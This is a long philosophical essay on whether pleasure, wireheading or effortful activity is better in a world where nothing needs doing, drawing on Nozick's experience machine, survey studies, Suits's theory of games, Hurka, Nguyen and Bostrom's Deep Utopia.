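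According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle also thought that pleasures differ in kind with the activities they belong to. One of his reasons was that pleasure in an activity strengthens it against competing activities. For example, lovers of the flute cannot attend to an argument when they hear somebody playing. If pleasure were the same whatever produced it, one would expect the flute to make the argument more enjoyable. On this view, the pleasure of geometry is a way of doing geometry well, so a pill could not provide it without the geometry.

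This view has trouble explaining moods. Gilbert Ryle revived something like it in the twentieth century, identifying enjoyment with doing attentively what one is inclined to do. Justin Gosling later objected that writers inspired by Ryle had neglected positive emotions and moods, which he considered the central cases. Ryle's account fits the enjoyment of proving a theorem, but it may not fit waking up cheerful.

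The three views treat the mathematician's options differently:

| Option | Pleasure as a feeling | Pleasure as an attitude | Pleasure as completing an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Proving the theorem | As much as it happens to cause | Pleased about a real proof | The pleasure of proving |
| (b) Contentless bliss | Perhaps the most of all | Possible only if she is pleased with the sensation itself | None, unless having a sensation is an activity |
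| (c) The pill | Possibly more than the proof | Pleased about a discovery she didn't make | Not the pleasure of proving |
| (d) A simulation in which she reasons | The same as (a), if it feels the same | Pleased about a real proof and unreal colleagues | The pleasure of proving |
| (d) A simulation that scripts her reasoning | The same again | Pleased about a proof that may not exist | Doubtful, since she may not be doing anything |

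Aristotle's view is the only one on which the same pleasure is impossible without the activity. Even if that view is right, the mathematician would still have to decide whether to take the pill, because Stock could agree to call what it provides something other than pleasure and then point out that it feels wonderful.

### The experience machine when nobody outside needs help

Nozick's machine makes this decision more vivid because it can supply the content that bare stimulation lacks. In the 1989 version, a person can program her experiences for the rest of her life, choosing from a library of suggestions if her imagination is poor. She won't remember having plugged in. An optional random device will provide uncertainty if she wants it.

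Many reasons for refusing the machine concern other people. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that a person on the machine cannot repay a debt, work for a political cause or help anyone in need. These reasons disappear in a solved world where her absence makes nobody worse off. They also disappear if hedonism is true and everyone else is on a machine, since she could then give them nothing that their machines don't.

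Nozick's own reasons mostly still apply. He says people want to do things and also to *be* a certain sort of person, but someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob" who is not brave, kind or witty. The contrast is weaker in a solved world than in ours, because people outside the tank might also have few occasions for courage, though they could still be witty.

He adds that the machine confines people to a man-made reality, without actual contact with anything deeper. This is a weak objection to option (d) when the mathematician does her own thinking, because the engineers who built her blackboard didn't decide which theorems are true.

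In one variation on Nozick's experience machine, a physicist inside the simulation works passionately on the laws that govern her simulated world. With accurate data, she could discover them, and her theory would be true of that world. But the machine reports eclipses that the simulation's physics would never produce, and it sends her results from particle collider runs that were never even simulated. It also makes her misread the data and commit elementary errors in reasoning. Her theory ends up inconsistent and inelegant, but she is awed by it.

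Her year could be as pleasant as that of a physicist who got everything right, but she lacks the understanding she was trying to get of how her world works. This has very little to do with her world being simulated. She would be just as badly off in a real laboratory if a colleague forged all her readings.

This case is harder for the hedonist than the usual one because it removes two distractions. Nobody outside is waiting for the physicist's results, and we needn't object to simulations as such. The hedonist can still say that nothing has gone wrong for her, but her whole career consists of caring whether she is right.

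### What people choose in surveys

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine but did not test this. Weijers (2014) presented Nozick's 1974 scenario, in which one plugs in for two years at a time, to roughly 80 students, and 84% refused. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71% refused.

Some of these refusals had little to do with reality. Weijers found that 34% of the people who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% gave reasons a hedonist could accept, such as that coming out every two years would be depressing. Löhr (2018) found similar failures of imagination in 39% of the ordinary people and 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, so philosophical training did not seem to help.

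But bad reasons can't explain the whole result. Of every 100 students in Weijers's survey, 84 refused, and about 29 of those had rejected part of the story. Without those 29, 55 refused and 16 accepted, so more than three quarters still chose reality. That share would be higher if we also left out anyone who accepted the machine without understanding it.

A more serious worry is that people prefer whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by reversing the choice. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

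De Brigard gave this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three versions. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with pills. An experience pill made life more pleasant but left people in touch with reality, while a "functioning pill" improved people's abilities instead of their experiences.

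| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine or stay out | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine or stay out | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill or not | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the functioning pill or not | 89% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for an unknown life | 46% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 87% |
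| de Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for Monaco | 50% |

Far more people were willing to stay in the machine than to enter it, which suggests that people usually refuse to enter partly because they are attached to their present lives. Weijers found something similar with his own versions of the thought experiment. When a person's most pleasant experiences so far had come from a machine, about 30% to 55% of students chose the machine, although some were choosing for somebody else.

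De Brigard's percentages are imprecise because each group had only 24 students. The difference between the 54% who chose to leave for an unknown life and the 50% who chose to leave for Monaco is one person. In a larger population, the share choosing to leave for an unknown life could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters.

Still, the Monaco result is odd if people care only about pleasure. Students promised wealth and an artistic career outside the machine were no more likely to choose to leave than students promised nothing. Perhaps they didn't want to lose their friends and families, even after learning that these had been part of a program. If so, the result is poor evidence about whether people value reality or pleasure, since attachment to particular people isn't quite the same as valuing either.

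People who care only about pleasure also have no obvious reason to leave for an unknown life. They would be giving up everyone they knew for something that might be worse, and a bias toward the status quo should also have inclined them to stay. About half still chose to leave. Some may have hoped for a better life, but it is at least as plausible that they wanted a real one. The prison result shows only that there are limits to what people will accept in order to live in reality, and Nozick never claimed otherwise.

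The pill results also fit Nozick's claim that people want to do things. People accepted pleasure more readily when they could keep their contact with the world, and nearly all of them accepted a pill that made them better at doing things. But familiarity may explain part of this, since people are used to pills but not to tanks. And unlike Stock's discovery pill, the experience pill does not make anyone think she has discovered something.

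*The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, by Kelly Inglis (2021), asks about a case closer to the mathematician's option (b). Everyone in the world is connected to a machine that provides pure pleasure without a simulated world, so nobody is neglecting anyone else. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. However, they might have been judging the future of humanity more than what would be good for each person, and they might have pictured B-19 instead of someone really enjoying herself.

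These results are still debated. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the reluctance to plug in. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But Second Life users can form real friendships because the other users are real people, whereas a person in Nozick's tank need not have contact with anyone else.

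Results like these don't seem to rule out a widespread intuition against hedonism, although hedonists think they do, according to *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018). An even split in the reversed cases is evidence of conflicting intuitions, and respondents to Inglis's survey opposed pure pleasure almost unanimously.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out two claims that Nozick's supporters need. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine when they set aside their responsibilities to others. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The surveys cast doubt on both claims. Even if both are true, they concern what people want, and something can matter to people without being good for them.

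We can't avoid these problems by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one simulated. Most people would presumably choose the real one. But they would give up no pleasure by choosing it, so anyone who suspects even slightly that reality matters should do the same. Their choice would show that they prefer reality when they lose no pleasure by it, but not whether the mathematician should give up 4 units of pleasure for it.

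### Can a hedonist explain the refusal?

Silverstein accepts that people want more than pleasant experience, but he argues that this does not refute hedonism, because people can want things that do them no good. In his example, tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People desire smoking for its own sake, get no pleasure from it, and refuse a cure. Smoking still does not seem good for them.

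The example of the smokers is less strange than Silverstein supposed, because it closely resembles wanting without liking. It is a good objection to the view that getting what one wants is always good. But it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view that full value needs both a real achievement and joy in it, since on that view the smokers lack full value because they have no joy, while the mathematician who enjoys her proof has both.

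Silverstein also suggests that people who reject the machine may be judging something other than well-being. A life on the machine might be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still go very well for the person living it. James Griffin, another philosopher of well-being, says he prefers reality because it would make his life better for him. Silverstein answers that judgments about well-being are hard to separate from these other judgments, and that Griffin may be mistaken about the source of his preference.

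Silverstein may be right about that, but the reply gives little support for recommending the button. The mathematician is deciding how to spend a year. If the year of bliss would be better for her but less admirable, she may reasonably choose the more admirable year, provided nobody else is worse off for it. The argument for directly taking the reward assumed that in a solved world an agent can choose only between her own states. But Silverstein defends hedonism about well-being by allowing that lives can be better or worse in ways other than well-being, and some of those ways don't depend on anybody needing help.

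His most ambitious argument is about where desires come from. In his example, he begins to study philosophy because he enjoys it. The enjoyment strengthens his desire until he wants to study philosophy for its own sake. He would then go on for a while even if it stopped making him happy, until repeated unpleasant experiences wore the desire away. People want to be in touch with reality for the same kind of reason, since being deceived has nearly always ended badly for them. So their refusal of the machine comes from past happiness and unhappiness, even though it leads them away from happiness in this one case.

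Silverstein adds Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism", the claim that people who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things. Sidgwick thought, for instance, that people can fully enjoy study only if curiosity takes their minds off themselves. So experience trains people to stop pursuing happiness directly. The machine is an exception, because someone who enters it only for happiness will get it. Silverstein concludes that our reaction to the machine is a good habit applied to a case it doesn't fit.

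Silverstein says that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake, but that happiness did much to produce those desires. Critics are therefore not quite fair when they object that his argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people pursue only pleasure, and that the surveys contradict this view.

A better objection is that the brain may not work this way. He assumes that happiness is what reinforces desire. But if wanting can grow without liking, as the electrode experiments suggest, the history of a desire need not lead back to happiness.

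Even if all our desires lead back to happiness, it doesn't follow that only happiness is good. Silverstein thinks that hedonism best explains why they lead there, but his explanation is psychological, and it works equally well whether or not anything besides happiness is good. A person may learn to care about her children partly because caring for them made her happy, but that is no reason to think that only her own happiness is at stake when one of them is ill.

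Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation of why achievement seems good. Roughly, people who valued achievement for its own sake would have done better than people who didn't, whether or not achievement had any value beyond its usefulness. This is a reason to be less confident that the mathematician's proof is good in itself. But evolution also explains why people enjoy sugar and sex, and hedonists don't usually conclude from this that pleasure has no value.

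Silverstein says that intuitions formed in a world where deception hurts are not reliable guides to a machine where it doesn't. The same doubt applies to intuitions in favor of pleasure, because people formed their high opinion of it in a world where it mostly came with food, company and success. Nobody has spent a year in contentless bliss, so anyone who is sure it would be wonderful is also guessing.

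Silverstein quotes a remaining challenge from D. W. Haslett, who wants a reason why something that could never affect our experiences would make us worse off. One answer is that the deluded physicist wanted to understand her world and doesn't. Haslett could reply that this only restates her desire, and he would be right. But the hedonist is in much the same position when asked why pleasure is good, since he can say little more than that it feels good.

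### Is fun an inefficient way to get pleasure?

In the discussion under *Natural wireheadings*, one participant calls it mistaken, "or at least, awfully inefficient", to want the things that cause fun as well as the fun itself. A proof takes months and may fail. If only the pleasure matters, it would be more efficient to find the best few seconds of somebody's life, such as the moment when her partner agrees to marry her, and simulate them over and over without the years that led up to them.

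But efficiency depends on the goal. A helicopter is an efficient way to reach the top of a mountain but is useless for climbing it. If the mathematician wants to prove the theorem, the pill isn't an efficient way to do so. The complaint about inefficiency holds only if she wants nothing but the pleasure, and that is what the complaint was supposed to show.

It is also weaker in a solved world than elsewhere. Nobody else needs her year or her electricity, so all she gives up by proving the theorem is the bliss she could have had instead, and the comparison is again between 10 and 6. A hedonist might reply that the resources she uses could run additional blissful minds. But if so, effort could still have made the world better by his standards.

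In another case from the same discussion, you are alone in the universe and always will be. After centuries of work you have finished your Theory of Everything, and your mind "strains under the ecstasy" of the discovery. You are in a room with two buttons. Button A returns your mind to its state thirty seconds ago and lets you relive those thirty seconds of bliss repeatedly for five minutes. Button B shows you five minutes of mildly amusing videos of cats dressed as anime characters.

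One participant picks A, "obviously", because it is the most fun. The person who invented the case would probably press B, though without much confidence, and would certainly press it if it offered a small new insight, such as another proof of Pythagoras's theorem, even though that would be less pleasant than the bliss.

Button A, unlike the discovery pill, gives you joy in a discovery you really made, and the theory you found is presumably true. At most you are wrong about the time, since on each of the ten runs you seem to have only just finished. So somebody who would refuse the pill because it deceives her could still press A. Aristotle might even have approved, since he thought people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. But he had in mind a person contemplating what she knows, and repeating thirty seconds of ecstasy may leave little room for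 that.

Cat videos are also a weak alternative to ecstasy. Someone who chooses ten rounds of ecstasy over them could consistently choose a year of mathematics over ecstasy.

The participant who pressed A has a more general argument. When he examines his enjoyment, he finds fewer than five simple components and no special complex pleasure. He solves difficult problems only because this is one of the few ways he knows to trigger the enjoyment of learning. If reading a dictionary triggered it, he would go back to studying Latin. So he sees no reason not to raise each component to its maximum directly. He calls this using the universe's cheat codes, and he describes the reluctance to use them as a security feature that evolution installed for its own benefit.

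The person who invented the buttons replies that she wants the challenge as well as the prize, and doesn't want to stare at a "You win" screen forever. She admits she can't say why. She also sees no more reason to limit her values to her own experience than to limit them to the green parts of the universe.

Later in the exchange, the defender of A finds a problem in his own reasoning. He imagines a mind with one function that rates possible actions and another that picks whichever action has the highest rating:

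$$a^* = \arg\max_a u(a)$$

The picking function uses only the ratings, so if somebody adds a dummy action to the list and gives it the highest possible rating, the function will choose it every time. Wireheading looks like a perfect success if we consider only the picking function. But the ratings came from $u$, which has its own criteria. If $u$ gives high ratings to proving theorems, a dummy action that proves nothing should get a low rating, and giving it a high one bypasses those criteria without satisfying them.

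He had been treating the picking function as the whole person. Once he counts the rating function as part of himself too, bypassing it seems wrong, and he withdraws his support for wireheading until he understands the matter better. He isn't fully convinced, because he still can't see how a brain made of firing neurons could care about anything except the firing. He also doesn't know how to find out what a person's criteria are, since what people say they want, what they find by introspection and what they choose often differ.

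## Can an activity be worth doing when its result is not needed?

By the end of the exchange about the two buttons, the defender of Button A was no longer sure what his criteria for rating actions were. Some criteria concern only the outcome, while others also concern how it came about. The second kind could give a person in a solved world a reason to prefer one of two activities that lead to the same result.

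Yudkowsky distinguishes valuations over 3D states, which depend on how the world is at one moment, from valuations over 4D states, which depend on a whole stretch of time. Curing cancer is a 3D goal. He imagines someone who could spend twenty years finding a cure, learning a great deal and making friends along the way, or buy one from an alien superintelligence for thirty dollars. She should buy it, because the suffering of a single patient outweighs any fun she could have solving the problem.

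In a race, by contrast, nobody needs the runner to be at the far end of the track, and she could get there without running. According to Yudkowsky, it matters that the other runners are real, that she might lose, and that she runs with her own skill and willpower. He thinks that goals like curing cancer can't be the long-run meaning of life, because once people achieve them, they are done. For lasting meaning, people need goals that are good to pursue and not only good to have achieved.

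We can write a history as $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, where each $s$ is a state of the world, including the people in it, and each $a$ is something the agent does. Someone with a preference over end states rates a history by $f(s_T)$, which depends only on the last state. Someone with a preference over histories rates it by $g(h)$, which can depend on any part of the sequence, including the last state, so they can still care about results.

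If only the external part of $s_T$ counts, and the mathematician's choice doesn't affect it, then proving the theorem, taking the pill and pressing the button are equally good. That gives her no more reason to press the button than to leave it alone. Her pleasure could break the tie, but so could the way she spent the year.

### Two mathematicians with the same memories

Suppose two mathematicians, Ann and Beth, have brains in exactly the same state on New Year's Eve. Each remembers months of false starts and a night in October when she saw how to prove a theorem. Ann really did all this, but Beth spent the year in dreamless sleep, and a technician put the memories into her brain on 30 December.

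If the world around them is also the same, the two cases must be equally good under every preference over end states, because $f$ has the same input in both. So anyone who thinks Ann's year went better has a preference over histories.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the distinction makes no real difference, because memories are physically encoded in the brain and a valuation of the present state can take the past into account through them. But Beth has all of Ann's memories, and the record in the brain is the same whether it is true or false. To find out that Beth's memories are false, we have to compare them with what happened during the year.

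The reader could answer that Ann and Beth did equally well. This is consistent, but it means he cares about the past only for its effects on the present. He could also include more of the universe in the present state, such as the technician's notes and the heat from Ann's desk lamp, now travelling through space. If the laws of physics are reversible, the complete state of the universe at midnight determines everything that happened before it, so the two cases must differ somewhere. But hardly anyone cares about the heat from a lamp for its own sake. It would matter to him only because Ann had worked under the lamp, so he would still have a preference over histories.

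Ann had feelings all year and Beth had none, which complicates the comparison between them. A hedonist who adds up pleasure over time, $\sum_t p_t$, will prefer Ann's year if she mostly enjoyed it. That sum depends on the whole year, so this hedonist also has a preference over histories. The technician could remove the difference in feeling by giving Beth a scripted year that feels just like Ann's. The two would then differ only in whether they did the work, as with the scripted kind of experience machine.

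Someone who cares about the whole course of events, and not only how it ends, can still prefer a long history of bliss. According to *The Person As Input*, we can tell whether someone values a process by asking whether she would rather be doing it or have it finished. Most people would rather have a clean toilet than be cleaning one, but they would rather be watching a film than have finished it. The post treats wireheading as skipping to the end. A commenter replies that it is the exact opposite, because people who want to wirehead want to be wireheading, not to have finished.

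The commenter is right that the test does not count against wireheading. The post also argues that a player's fear and relief in a game depend on what she does, whereas an electrode would produce the same feelings in anybody. Real electrodes probably would not, since their effects vary from one brain to another. But even a device tuned to one person's brain would produce feelings that do not depend on her decisions, and that may be the difference the post is describing.

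| What the rating depends on | Ann or Beth (asleep all year)? | A year of fun or a year of bliss? |
|---|---|---|
| The external end state | Tie | Tie |
| The whole end state, including memories | Tie | Whichever leaves her in a better state |
| Pleasure added up over the year | Ann, if she enjoyed her year on balance | Bliss, if it feels better |
| What she did during the year | Ann, if it was worth doing | Fun, if it was worth doing |

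The distinction between end states and histories therefore allows fun to be better than bliss, but doesn't show that it is. Someone who prefers fun still has to explain why it is good to do something when nobody needs the result. Games are a useful test case because hardly anybody needs their results even now.

### Suits's definition of a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He disagreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that the things people call games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) sets out the longer version of Suits's definition, which has four parts.

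1. The player tries to bring about some state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game. In golf, this is the ball's being in the hole. Suits calls it the *prelusory goal*, from the Latin *ludus*, meaning play.
2. She uses only the means that the rules permit, the *lusory means*. A golfer hits the ball with a club.
3. The *constitutive rules* forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
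4. She accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible. This is the *lusory attitude*.

Suits counts mountaineering as a game, because a dedicated climber would refuse to take an escalator to the top. A duel to the death without rules is not a game, since each fighter uses the most efficient means he has. Ring Around the Rosie isn't one either, because the children follow a script and have no goal to reach.

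The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that the definition is too broad. A state could punish people more efficiently if it didn't have to justify each punishment, and an army could win faster by torturing prisoners and bombing civilians. So lawful punishment and humane warfare would seem to be games. Yorke thinks Suits may have to accept this, but the fourth part of the definition seems to exclude both. People accept the ban on torture because torture is terrible, whereas golfers accept the ban on carrying the ball because there would be no golf without it.

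Suits also held that nobody can win a game by breaking its rules, because a person who breaks them is no longer playing. Someone who drops the ball into the hole by hand achieves the prelusory goal of golf but does not win. A player who commits a foul with a fixed penalty is still playing, since the rules provide for it.

The mathematician may be playing a game in this sense. Her prelusory goal is to have a proof, her rule is that she may not look it up, and she accepts the rule because otherwise there would be no proving to do. But if she wants to understand the theorem, and would understand it better by working out the proof than by reading it, then working it out is the best means to her goal and she isn't playing a game.

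### A Utopia with only games left

Suits used his definition to describe an ideal society. Its citizens control machines by telepathy that do all the work. New forms of therapy or drugs have cured every psychological disturbance. People have acquired all knowledge, and they have no government or art. Suits argues that only games would be left to occupy them.

Two of the people he imagines there still want to do something useful. John Striver has grown bored with leisure and wants to work, so he builds houses, although he could get one just by asking. William Seeker wants to make scientific discoveries, although he could look up all the answers on the computers. Each chooses a less efficient method because he wants the activity, so both are playing games. The mathematician in her full library is in much the same position as Seeker.

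Suits's conclusion is too strong if it means that only games could be worth doing. A person can listen to birds without overcoming any obstacle. Suits himself gives Aristotle's contemplation of the Unmoved Mover as an example of a serious activity done for its own sake. Such contemplation might be possible in Utopia, and it is not obviously a game.

Suits thought that work was meant to make itself unnecessary. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he calls prudent actions self-defeating in principle. People act prudently when they give up something good, such as leisure, because they can't otherwise get something better, such as survival. But prudence also aims to reduce the number of good things people have to give up, ideally to zero. If it succeeded completely, nobody would have any reason to be prudent.

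This might make Utopia the natural end of technological progress without making it a good place to live. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) considers a reading on which Suits only predicts that we will end up there, and notes that we would then be lucky that it was also the ideal of existence. Yorke finds that Suits describes his Utopia as "the ideal of existence" in one place and as logically inevitable but not ideally desirable in another. The claim that Utopia is ideal needs a separate argument, since people can succeed in getting rid of something they will miss.

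The Grasshopper fears how people would react to learning that all their activities are games, because he thinks most people will not find life worth living unless they can believe they are doing something useful. In one vision, the Utopians persuade themselves that their games are necessary for human survival, so they ban the machines and destroy Utopia. In another, people who learn that they have only been playing games vanish on the spot, because their lives now seem to them "a mere stage play or empty dream".

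Suits was less gloomy in an earlier paper (1970). He thought that a person who discovered she was playing a game might be upset or delighted, depending on what she thought of games and of how to live. She would probably stop playing if she was upset, and play better if she was delighted. The Grasshopper's fear is therefore partly about what people now think of games. That fear would be a good reason to tell people gently that they are playing one, but it doesn't show that those who despair are right about their lives.

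It is also hard for us to judge how good such a life would be. Yorke argues that the cultural gap between us and the people of Utopia would be so wide that we can't imagine their games, and so we have no rational reason to accept that playing them is the ideal of existence. This is a fair objection to calling game-playing the ideal, but the mathematician's case requires only the more modest claim that playing a game can be worthwhile.

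### Why would a useless achievement be good?

In 2006, the philosopher Thomas Hurka defended the more modest claim that playing games is one good among many, not the supreme one. He accepts Suits's definition. The main argument, as New Statesman (2019) summarizes it, is that a ball's rolling into a hole in the ground has no value, so any value in playing golf, apart from the fun, has to come from successfully meeting a challenge.

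Hurka thinks a difficult activity can be worth doing even if its result is worthless. Many philosophers would disagree because they assume, with Aristotle, that when people do something to produce a result, the value of doing it must come entirely from the value of the result. Hurka sees no reason to believe this. He explains why difficulty is good by starting from knowledge. Understanding a law that explains many facts seems better than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach, because the law connects the facts to one another. Similarly, a chess player who carries out a long plan relates many moves to a single goal. It is good to be able to organise one's actions like this, and difficult activities usually demand it.

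This explains why difficulty isn't the same as pain. The rats that crossed Olds's electrified grid endured painful shocks to reach the lever, but they needed little planning. It also explains why pressing the lever is hardly an achievement. If a wirehead had to solve a chess problem before each pulse of current, her achievement would be solving the problem, and it would be no smaller if somebody cut the wire.

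Difficulty also depends on ability, and in a solved world people could change their abilities. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, mentions nanobots that could exercise people's bodies while they sleep and brain editing that could give them new skills without study. If the mathematician had her brain edited until the theorem was as easy as adding two numbers, proving it would be no achievement. She could move on to harder theorems or add a rule against such editing.

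Sharpe (2023), in *Challenging Utopia*, similarly distinguishes the *product value* of a task from its *process value*. Cleaning streets usually has only product value, building sandcastles has only process value, and teaching has both. Sharpe defines process value as the subjective value a person experiences in doing the task. A defender of the button could accept this definition and reply that a device should therefore be able to supply the experience. Hurka's argument is less open to this reply, because whether a person carried out a complicated plan does not depend on what she felt.

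Yorke quotes Hurka on the value of processes but then makes a mistake that this distinction helps to identify. Yorke compares a man who builds a kit car for amusement with a man who has the same experience on an experience machine. He says the only difference is that the first man ends up with a car, which hardly matters in a world where anyone can wish for one. But the first man also built a car, and if the second man's experience was scripted, he built nothing. On Hurka's account this is the important difference, and it would remain even if somebody immediately crushed the car.

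Hurka's explanation works less well for easy games. A family can spend a very good evening playing snakes and ladders, although winning depends entirely on the dice. Hurka can say that they had fun, but if fun is only a pleasant feeling, the button might provide more of it. He would then have shown only that difficult games are better than pressing the button. Tasioulas, replying to Hurka, treated play as more basic than achievement in explaining what is good about games. If play is good in itself, the family's evening has value beyond the pleasure, even though nobody achieved anything.

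The objection that calling play good in itself explains nothing is partly right, but Hurka's explanation also has to end somewhere. He says that games are good because they are difficult, and that difficulty is good because it demands complex organisation. This will not convince a person who sees nothing good in complex organisation.

### Wanting to win and wanting to try

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing a game. In *achievement play*, a person plays because she values winning, while in *striving play* she takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. Suppose a woman and her husband are equally good at a board game, and she finds a book of strategies. She should read it in secret if she only wants to win, but leave it alone if she wants a close game. Even if she leaves it alone, she will try as hard as she can to beat him once they start playing.

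People usually choose means to reach an end they want, but a striving player adopts the end of winning because she wants the struggle to achieve it. This helps explain how someone can care about a result that nobody needs. She has to want to win while she plays, because otherwise there would be no struggle. When the game is over she can stop caring who won, and she has not wasted her evening if she lost.

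Butler's point about appetites applies here too. A player who wants only the pleasure of winning will get very little of it, since that pleasure depends on wanting to win. The striving player deliberately makes herself want to win.

A hedonist can accept all of this and still ask why the player wants the struggle. If she wants it because it is absorbing and pleasant, a machine could perhaps give her the same experience without the board game, but it could not if she wants to have really struggled. Nguyen's distinction explains how the player's aims fit together, but it doesn't settle this question, because people can value a struggle for either reason, and many probably value it for both and have never had to choose.

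### When a "win" button is always at hand

Yudkowsky tells a story about what happens when the only aim of a game is to win. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games to avoid boredom. But the games are hard, so programs help players who get stuck. Having one programmer make a game harder and another make it easier then seems wasteful, so somebody makes it easier from the start. In the end everyone stares at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

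*The Person As Input* describes a player of *Doom*, an early shooting game, who used a cheat code known as god mode to become invincible. He enjoyed it very much for perhaps ten minutes, and then he was bored. He switched on unlimited ammunition to get rid of the monsters faster, and then the ability to walk through walls so that he could go straight to each exit. He was relieved when the game was over.

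Suits's definition explains what went wrong. Reaching the exit is only the prelusory goal, and the cheat codes gave the player that goal without the obstacles. No button can win a game for someone, just as nobody can win at golf by dropping the ball into the hole by hand. A "win" button is therefore a faster way to get what the player wants only if all she wants is the prelusory goal.

An easier method is also available in almost every game that people already play. Newspapers print the answers to crosswords. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book points out that a climber could take a helicopter to the top of Everest, but everyone would regard this as cheating. These activities survive because people can choose not to use the easier method. By Suits's definition, the activities even require that an easier method exist, since an obstacle is unnecessary only if there is some way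 around it.

But the *Doom* player gave up the game gradually, without ever deciding to. Each cheat was a reasonable response to the boredom the previous one had caused. A striving player is at particular risk of this because she really does want to win while she is absorbed in the game. At the hardest moment, pressing the button would give her the win, and she has to remember why she decided to want it. The mathematician would have to do this every day for a year, with the library down the hall. She might manage it easily, or she might spend half her effort resisting the urge to go there.

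Danger is another exception. A climber who can call for rescue from any crevasse isn't risking her life, even if she never calls. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended and a fall can kill. The review asks what should happen if a dying climber shouts that she regrets her choice, and whether some zones should lack even a safe word. A society that let her die to keep the climb meaningful would be choosing to leave a solvable problem unsolved, and its world would be solved only in the sense that people had wanted the rules that led to her death.

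Yorke raises a related difficulty for Suits. Games have to be voluntary, but Suits's Utopians have nothing else to do, so their games look like compulsory attempts to overcome necessary obstacles. Yorke's solution is that they can stop using their machines, and would then have to work. But if they could switch the machines back on whenever they liked, their work would still be unnecessary, and Striver on his roof would still be playing a game. His activity would become work again only if the decision to stop using the machines were irrevocable. Astral Codex Ten imagines something like this, an Amish village where the farmers really will go hungry if the corn doesn't grow.

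All this assumes that nobody else needs the result. If somebody does, the player should press the button. Yorke argues that the owner of the result machine would need an irrefutable reason not to cure every form of cancer with it immediately. Nozick's complaint that such a machine would live our lives for us is not a good enough reason. Yorke adds that if the complaint were only that machines reduce human effort, it would also apply to sewing machines and aeroplanes. He finds it highly implausible that a plane lives a passenger's life for her, so he takes Nozick to be objecting only to machines that remove the effort completely.

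Whether Nozick's complaint is plausible depends on what the passenger wanted. If she wanted to be in Rome for a meeting, the plane does nothing for her that she would rather have done herself. But if she wanted to make a pilgrimage on foot, flying to Rome doesn't achieve her goal. The complaint is reasonable about goals like the pilgrimage, which may be most of the goals left in a solved world.

### Bostrom's solved world

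In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what would give life meaning if people developed superintelligence safely and used it well. In this solved world, people can even change human nature as they like. Hammerton explains that Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which nobody needs a job, from *deep redundancy*, in which even exercise and study are pointless because a machine could produce the same results. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could deal with shallow redundancy, so most of the book is about deep redundancy.

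He describes five sources of value that would remain: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and entanglement with other people and their traditions. By texture he means what an experience is like and what it is of, beyond how pleasant it is.

Bostrom defends a life of bliss more firmly than most philosophers do. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, he urges readers not to dismiss it just because drugs are a tawdry approximation to it. The review gives the example of someone walking through the woods at sunrise, feeling the joy of a child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. If that seems meaningless, engineers could add the feeling of meaning, which people already report from drugs such as MDMA. At worst, then, people would live in perfect bliss forever, and the remaining complaint is that they would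 feel fulfilled without having anything to feel fulfilled about.

This defence is only partial. It assumes that the engineers know how to wirehead people safely, and the cases of patients with electrodes give little reason to expect that soon. Its most attractive example also includes more than bliss. The walker has woods and a sunrise, and if she can attend to them, some of the value may come from her experience of them. Einstein's excitement is another version of the discovery pill, since it came from beginning to understand something. Without the woods and the borrowed discovery, only contentless bliss remains, which is harder to find attractive.

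Texture allows people to do something better than feel good, even if they never produce anything. They could appreciate art and science with minds engineered to appreciate them better. If they ran out of great art, they could still drink tea. Bostrom remarks that the 162,330th cup may be no less valuable than one drunk a century earlier. The number is probably a reference to Yudkowsky's carver, whose last table leg was his 162,329th. Like the carver, the tea drinker has nothing left to learn, but it would be strange to tell her that she might as well be wireheading.

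Artificial purpose includes games and anything else that people or machines set up to give someone a reason to make an effort. In an extreme example from Astral Codex Ten, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, with a device to make A sad if A can't do it unaided. B now has to climb to help somebody. A has a purpose too, because the pledge gives B something worthwhile to do.

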